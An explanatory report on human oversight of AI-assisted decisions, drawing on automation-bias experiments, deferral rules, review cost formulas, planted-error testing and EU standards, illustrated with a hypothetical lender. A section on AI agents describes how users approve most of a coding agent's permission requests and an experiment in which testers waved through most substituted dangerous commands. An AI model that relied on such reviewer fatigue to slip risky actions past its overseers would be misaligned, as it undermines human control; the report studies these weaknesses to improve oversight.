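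An experiment measured the two effects separately by having 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals check 200 MRI scans for damage to a knee ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The two readings were two weeks apart and in random order. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* dates the experiment to 2023. The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

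With the AI's help, the clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the clinician had been right unaided and went wrong when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis. This percentage can make the AI look harmful, but the clinicians had made about 1,020 mistakes without it. The effect on their accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

| | AI right (about 7,270 readings) | AI wrong (about 730 readings) |
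|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians right with AI | 99% | 67% |

The clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong, but they would have done better on those scans without its advice. They almost never rejected a correct diagnosis from the AI.

Experience reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The AI misled clinicians outside sports medicine an average of 4.5 times each, and senior specialists 1.6 times. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them, which suggests that asking reviewers whether they over-rely on a system won't reveal much. The setting was artificial because the clinicians examined no patients and looked for only one injury.

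Reviewers had done much worse in an experiment with mammograms, also from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

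The tasks may explain part of the difference. The radiologists chose a category on a graded scale of suspicion, where neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, whereas a torn ligament is often visible. The mammogram figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so, like the Pakistani trial, they don't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

The lender's officers would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the knee clinicians did. A skilled enough clinician could find the right diagnosis in the scan, but nothing in a loan file shows for certain whether an applicant would have repaid. The medical results are a better guide to how often officers would catch errors in the file itself, such as someone else's debt listed as the applicant's.

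### Debt cases in Los Angeles

People who review cases without AI also make mistakes. If a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a US court can rule for the creditor by default after checking that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

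The researchers then built an assistant that uses language models to check each requirement and cites the passages in the file that support its answers. In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most on requirements that involved a long search through documents.

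The students had more time than court staff, so the result is probably conservative. The correct answers were less certain than in the knee study, because they came from a majority vote among law students the researchers had trained. On one requirement, about the date of the last payment, two of these law students gave the same answer only 88% of the time. The assistant may also have caused some mistakes that the overall gain hides, as happened with the knee scans.

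The assistant directs the reviewer to a document to read, while the lender's score gives the officer a conclusion. A lender could similarly show the officer the record of a debt, with the debtor's name and address, next to the applicant's details.

### When reviewers override good advice

The largest of these experiments found that people followed AI advice too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair.

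The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well on these tasks. About a third chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

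Participants were equally likely to follow either model, but did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The AI still affected whom participants chose. Without it, they slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. Human overseers can therefore fail to stop a system's discrimination and add their own. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight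 alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Two features of the experiment may have made the overseers perform worse than they would at work. First, they saw only the six facts that the generic model used, so they couldn't use knowledge that the AI lacked. In later interviews, some participants said they were good at judging an applicant's particular situation. Second, the experiment paid them for picking good performers, not for fairness. The generic model was more accurate in the researchers' tests, at 91.7% against 84.5% for lending, so participants could earn more by following it. This incentive may be realistic, though, because many lenders also reward performance, and participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

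Doctors can also make too little use of good AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 doctors access to a language model. These doctors did not do significantly better than those who used conventional resources, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Some doctors may have rejected the model's correct answers, and others may not have known how to ask for them.

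Agreement between a person and a machine can make under-reliance worse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. They failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

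### What earlier studies found

Earlier research had cast doubt on people's ability to spot a system's errors. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss their court date if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk estimate made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the algorithm was. Seeing the estimates also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky.

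A year later, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported a more encouraging case from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A software fault had miscalculated some of the risk scores shown to the call screeners, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, they were professionals doing their jobs, and they had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score.

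In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. One explanation is that people who are better at a task are better at knowing when to ignore advice.

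Deployers often send people only the cases in which the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants adopted the AI's wrong answer on these questions more often than not. Asking people for help with hard cases is therefore much less useful if they see the AI's answer first.

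### Which remedies have worked

Most advice on automation bias has little evidence behind it. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked. Individual experiments have tested several remedies.

Reviewers can record a decision before seeing the system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that forced people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. A lender that hid the system's score until loan officers had recorded a provisional decision might therefore face complaints from them. Officers may also be slower to accept a correct score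 once they have committed to an answer, so the lender would have to watch for under-reliance.

Studies conflict on whether explanations help reviewers catch incorrect outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points without explanations and by about nine with them. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

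The most favourable recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw the diagnosis alone were 5 points more accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

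Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists find its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses offer little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. The model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, instead of 15. In a comparison limited to cases where the model did equally well in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this comparison excluded some of the cases where AI help made the most difference. The benefit of showing the reasoning may have come from better advice, or from radiologists' greater willingness to accept good advice.

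Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, following its first suggestion between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time when it was wrong. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early, so a format can have the opposite of its intended effect. These percentages come from only a few cases, because the model was wrong in four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

**Confidence displays.** In the knee study, the screen showed how reliable each AI diagnosis was, and the researchers warned clinicians not to depend on those with low confidence. Those diagnoses still misled clinicians most often. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a trial with 72 doctors. ChatGPT-5.1's advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw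 the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings in this trial came from three other language models, which may be why they worked better. A second system can flag an error that the first made with full confidence. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which helped. The method could also backfire if all the models made the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

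The researchers in the knee study used their existing readings to estimate what would have happened if the system had hidden its diagnosis for the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. It would have misled clinicians 41.7% less often, but their total mistakes would have fallen by only 8.6%, from 290 to 265. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that withholding outputs helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but that showing everything was better when the AI was more accurate.

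**Training and warnings.** A 20-hour course did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. Vicente and Matute (2026) report that warning people about the risk of AI error makes them less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which telling people they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but ratings on several separate factors did. This result counts against the idea that making reviewers accountable is enough to make them check more carefully.

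*Check the box!*, an experiment on personnel selection, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output. More checking takes more time, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of time. In the Los Angeles audit, the trained students spent 14.1 minutes on a case, compared with about four minutes for court attorneys, but the students also had detailed guidelines, and three of them checked each case.

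The remedies that worked best gave reviewers something new to check the output against, such as a cited document or another model's rating. Telling reviewers to be careful doesn't help them decide which outputs to doubt.

### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

Ben Green argued in 2022 that a law relying on human reviewers may do harm if they often miss errors. He had examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. In his view, people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give a false sense of security that makes it easier for a government to adopt a system too flawed to use without supervision. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

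The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

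When an applicant complains about a stranger's debt on her record, the lender could likewise discipline the officer who confirmed the refusal but leave in place the matching rule that put the debt there. The officer was responsible for the decision but had no control over the rule. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

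The experiments only partly support the first step of Green's argument. The knee clinicians caught most of the AI's errors, and so did the radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone or with its reasoning. The claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule.

The argument applies less to the AI Act than to Article 22 of the GDPR, because the Act's Article 14 adds oversight to separate requirements on matters such as data and accuracy. Under Article 22, the prohibition no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved, and the deployer doesn't have to show that this person catches any errors.

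### What a person can add

One reply to Green is that reviewers sometimes have information the system lacks. The call screeners in Allegheny County could compare a score with what the caller had told them. A loan officer can telephone an applicant, hear that she has never dealt with the company that reported the debt, and remove it. Experiments that give people and AI the same facts, as the Joint Research Centre's did, are good evidence about officers who read the same data as the system. They don't test the benefit of extra information, so they are weak evidence about reviewers who hear from the applicant.

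Other defenders of human review value it for reasons besides accuracy. On this view, someone who loses a home or a job is entitled to have a person consider their case, even if a machine would reach the same result. Ji points out that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system, and not on whether the person subject to the decision can still understand and question it. Human review can also serve accountability, because a court or a manager can ask an officer for reasons and judge whether they were good.

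Both benefits depend on how the review is done. Review does nothing for an applicant's dignity if the officer clicks "approve" without opening the file. Nor does it improve accountability if the officer can only give the system's reasons, and by Elish's argument, it may make accountability worse.

A review meant to respect people's dignity can also make decisions less accurate. The officer who reversed 240 refusals at random made 80 more mistakes than the system had, and most of those mistakes left people with loans they couldn't repay. It is hard to justify imposing such a review on everyone to respect their dignity. The argument is stronger for people who ask for a review, since they have decided a hearing is worth the delay and the risk of a mistake.

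Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the oversight it plans. The agency's proposal would then go to democratic review. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions, and his requirements are compatible with both replies. An agency that believes its staff know things the system doesn't can test whether they use that knowledge to correct errors. If an agency instead defends review on grounds of dignity, it can say so, but it should not then count the reviewer as a safeguard against mistakes.

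## How to design and test a review process

A lender that wants its officers to correct mistaken refusals has to choose which refusals they review, then test whether they catch the mistakes. Where Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated refusals, a person has to consider every one, but the lender can still choose which files get a longer review.

### When a review is worth its cost

The usual starting point is Chow's rule, published in 1970, for a system that can either classify a case or decline to. Suppose a wrong classification costs 1 and declining costs c, which is less than a half. The system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. If q is the probability that an applicant will repay, the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works like this:

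- if q is above 1 − c, predict repayment
- if q is between c and 1 − c, decline to predict
- if q is below c, predict default.

With c = 0.2, the system decides alone when q is above 80% or below 20%, and a person gets everything in between.

The rule depends on good probability estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing the probabilities exactly is impossible in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) says that they are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. But the system doesn't need exact values. With c = 0.2, estimating q at 88% or 96% leads to the same decision, which is correct as long as q really is above 80%.

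Chow's rule also gives declining a fixed cost, whatever the reviewer then does with the case. For refusals, a simple formula can take the reviewer into account. The lender sends a refusal to review when

p × d × L > r

Here p is the chance that the refusal is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the cost of a wrong refusal and r the cost of a review. If d is 0.6, L is €500 and r is €10, a review is worthwhile when p is above 3.3%, because 10 ÷ (0.6 × 500) ≈ 0.033.

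A file rarely shows that someone would have repaid, so a catch rate of 0.6 is far too optimistic for most of the invented lender's wrong refusals. At that rate, officers should review every refusal, since a third are wrong. If they catch only 5% of wrong predictions, the share of refusals that must be wrong to justify review rises to 40%. Officers should then review applicants who scored just below the cut-off, half of whom would have repaid, but not those with lower scores, of whom about one in five would have.

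Errors in the file itself are easier to catch. If 15% of refusals contain one, as in the earlier random sample, and officers catch 60% of them, a €10 review saves €45 on average.

### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also reverse correct refusals. Let w be the chance that they do so and C the average cost of the resulting loan. The condition becomes

p × d × L > r + (1 − p) × w × C

If officers wrongly reverse 1% of correct refusals and each of those loans costs €3,000, the threshold rises from 3.3% to about 12%, with the other figures unchanged. A small rate of wrong reversals matters this much because most files near the threshold are correct refusals.

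The threshold also depends on whose losses the lender counts. If €500 is only its own lost profit, the formula leaves out the loss to an applicant who can't repair the car she drives to work. Adding €2,000 for her loss would lower the threshold from 12% to under 3%. Some harms, such as discrimination or losing a home, have no sensible price, and the lender would do better to refer cases involving them regardless of the threshold.

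### Sending cases to whoever decides them better

Referring a case to a person because the system is uncertain helps little if the person would do no better. Learning-to-defer methods compare the system's likely errors with the person's. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues framed learning to defer in 2018 as a way to improve the accuracy and fairness of people and AI together. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated the prediction and the decision to refer as a single problem.

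Suppose the lender has 100 applications from self-employed people and 100 from recent graduates, but its officers have time for only 100:

| | System's mistakes | Officers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed people | 30 | 15 |
| Recent graduates | 40 | 45 |

Without any review, there would be 70 mistakes in total. If the lender refers the graduates to the officers because the system does worse on that group, the total rises to 75. It falls to 55 if the lender instead refers the self-employed applicants, the group on which the officers improve most.

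To learn this pattern, the lender needs past cases with the officers' decisions and the right answers. It mostly lacks the right answers for refused applicants, because they had no loan to repay. If it uses the officers' decisions as the right answers, the system will learn that the officers are always right.

The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) doesn't cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability, so the lender would need to measure its officers' accuracy again after a change in staff or training. The paper also warns of over-reliance on imperfect experts and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision.

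### Confident mistakes

Any method that relies on the system's own confidence will miss some of the worst errors, because a system can't report uncertainty about something it hasn't detected. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, because systems often can't reliably assess their own limits. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue unless someone has built in a way to hand over.

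A stranger's debt on an applicant's record can likewise lead the system to predict with high confidence that she will default. If the lender takes p from that prediction, p will be low and the file will never reach an officer, who could have caught the mistake.

The lender therefore needs to refer some cases for reasons that don't depend on the score. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts a person when declared income conflicts with income records. The lender could do the same when the address on a debt differs from the applicant's, or when an applicant is unlike the people the system was tested on.

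It should also review a random sample of the remaining refusals, since nobody can write a trigger for a fault they haven't thought of. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups. It also points out that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

### How much reviewing can officers do?

Reading 2,400 refusals at ten minutes each takes 400 hours. Suppose the lender has a month, with 20 working days, and two officers who can each read files for six hours a day. They have 240 hours in total, enough to read 1,440 files at ten minutes each or all 2,400 at six minutes each.

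If 15% of the files contain a mistake, the 1,440 files contain 216, and officers who catch 60% will correct about 130. If they instead spend six minutes on each file and read them all, there will be 360 mistakes to find. They will correct 144 if the shorter time reduces their catch rate to 40%, but only 108 if it falls to 30%. The lender can't tell which arrangement is better without measuring the catch rate at both speeds.

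A lender that must involve a person in every refusal can't select only 1,440 files for review. It has to find another 160 hours of reviewer time, speed up the reviews without reducing them to a formality, or delay some refusal letters until the next month.

The delay a review adds also depends on the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that refer cases to a limited number of experts, where each referral adds to the congestion. Referring fewer cases when the queue is long is efficient, but it would make an applicant's chance of a review depend on how many other people applied that week. That is hard to defend to someone refused in a busy week. Adding staff for busy periods would be fairer.

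Reviewers don't always use limited time well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors the AI was likely to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. These are participants' opinions, so they don't show which approach finds the most errors.

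### Approving an AI agent's actions

The same limit applies to people who supervise AI agents. An agent can take hundreds of actions in a day, such as running commands or changing files, and its user may have to approve many of them. Reviewing 200 requests for a minute each would take more than three hours.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of its plans, so they do object when the question is broader and less frequent. Most of the permission requests were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them.

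In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with an AI agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check blocks safe ones. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is far too low for approval requests to be the main safeguard.

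A better design asks for approval less often and reserves it for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. An agent working for the lender could collect bank statements freely but need an officer's approval to change an applicant's record. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An automated check also can't replace a person where the law requires one, so an officer would still have to consider any refusal the agent proposed.

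Regulators are still working out what they expect. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents between 8 October and 20 November 2026, and that this evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

### Checklists and experiments

An auditor can test oversight with a checklist or with an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of checklist items: whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust outputs too much, whether their training was adequate, and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

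Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a lender could meet every item while its officers miss most errors. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, because one could always add another item about the officers' skills, shift lengths or the screen they use.

Experiments measure what the lender wants to know, but they take time and expertise. Their results may not apply to another task, and the lender may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change. In their paper, Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using the checklist and running an experiment where it gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

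Punzi and colleagues wrote a checklist of questions for recruitment systems that covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, but they left empirical evaluation to future work. A provider that answers the questions carefully will have better documentation, but won't know how many wrong rankings a recruiter would notice.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system could alone. A lender should decide which goal it wants to meet before it designs a test. Loan officers who catch many of the system's errors but also reverse many of its correct refusals may meet the second goal and still make the results worse overall.

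Their framework also describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. It lists five conditions for this to work, which the lender can use to find out why an officer missed a stranger's debt:

| Condition | In this case | Remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The screen shows the debtor's name and address | Add the record to the screen |
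| The officer detects it | The officer notices that the address is different | Highlight the difference |
| The officer interprets it correctly | The officer considers that the debt may not be hers | Train officers on past mistakes |
| The officer is able to act | The officer has authority to disregard the debt | Change the officer's permissions |
| The intervention is feasible | The refusal letter has not gone out | Hold letters until the review is finished |

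More training would help with only some of these failures. For example, a course on automation bias won't help officers catch the error if they can't see the debtor's name.

Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system and of compliance with the rules. They tried out a template for documenting these arrangements in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other.

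### Planting errors

The lender can measure its officers' catch rate most directly by planting errors it already knows about. It could invent applicants, give 50 of them someone else's debt or a misread income, and mix their refusals with 500 that contain no mistake. Changing real applicants' files would be wrong, because an officer who missed the error might refuse a real person a loan.

Suppose the officers catch 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, a 95% interval calculated as

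0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50)

Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 370 planted errors. The calculation also treats the 50 results as independent, which they aren't if one careless officer made most of the misses.

The 500 correct refusals matter just as much. If the officers reverse 5 of them, the measured rate of wrong reversals is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. In the fuller formula, that range moves the threshold for review between about 6% and 21%, while the uncertainty about the catch rate moves it only between about 10% and 15%. A test with many planted errors but few correct refusals would therefore leave the lender unsure about the rate that affects its decision most.

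Officers may be more alert in a test than at work, particularly if one file in eleven contains an error. The EDPS describes a method used in airport security to avoid this problem, called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals during normal screening and immediately shows operators whether they caught them. The lender could plant an error in one of every 100 files, though it would then need 5,000 files to include 50 errors. Immediate feedback helps officers learn, but the later results then come from officers who have had extra training.

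Planted errors can also test the wider process. The lender could give several officers files with the same fault and see whether anyone reports a pattern. If each officer corrects their own file and says nothing, the lender would probably miss a faulty matching rule.

The same method can show whether a second reviewer is worthwhile. If two officers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, because only 16% of errors get past both. The EDPS distinguishes reviews in parallel, where neither person knows the other's decision, from reviews in sequence, where the second person checks the first person's decision. An officer who sees a colleague's approval may look less carefully, so two officers reviewing in sequence could catch less than 84%. Either arrangement can double the reviewing time.

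Planted errors can't measure how well officers spot wrong predictions, because there is no right answer about whether an invented applicant would have repaid. Officers need to know that the lender will use the results to improve the process. If the lender punishes individuals for misses, officers may protect themselves by reversing any decision that looks slightly odd.

### Why override rates prove little

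Lenders already record how often officers override the system, but that figure cannot replace a test because it does not show how many errors officers miss. An override rate of 3% could mean that 3% of outputs are wrong and officers catch them all, or that 30% are wrong and officers catch one in ten.

Setting a target for the override rate makes the rate even less useful. If the lender expects officers to override 10% of refusals, officers can meet the target by choosing the refusals that are easiest to justify reversing.

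Changes in the override rate are more informative. If it falls from 8% to 2% in a month, the system may have improved, the applicants may have changed, or the officers may have stopped reading. Planted errors can help separate these explanations, because officers who still catch them as often as before probably haven't stopped reading. Time stamps also help, because an officer who confirms 60 refusals in 20 minutes can't have read them.

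### The European standard is still a draft

A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. BSI published the British version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. Following the standard doesn't give a provider the legal presumption that it complies with Article 14 until the standard is final and listed in the EU's Official Journal.

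According to the table of contents from DIN, the draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on how much time people have to react, on overload, and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. These subjects are relevant to a lender that has 400 hours of reviewing to do and 240 hours of staff time to do it in. However, DIN describes the draft as primarily intended for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a lender that buys its system would mostly depend on the provider's instructions.

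The clause on testing for automation bias could make the biggest difference to what providers and lenders do. Requiring them to report how many planted errors reviewers caught, and how many correct outputs reviewers reversed, would let an authority compare review processes. Requiring only a record that a test took place wouldn't allow that comparison. A single pass mark for every use would be harder to justify, because missing a tumour and missing a misread income don't cause the same harm.

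An international draft standard, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until 16 February 2026. It may offer useful advice, but following an international standard doesn't give a system the EU's presumption of compliance unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

Outsiders have had trouble following how standards organisations make these choices. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about their work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to loan applicants because the standard could influence how many mistaken refusals a lender can miss and still count as having effective oversight.
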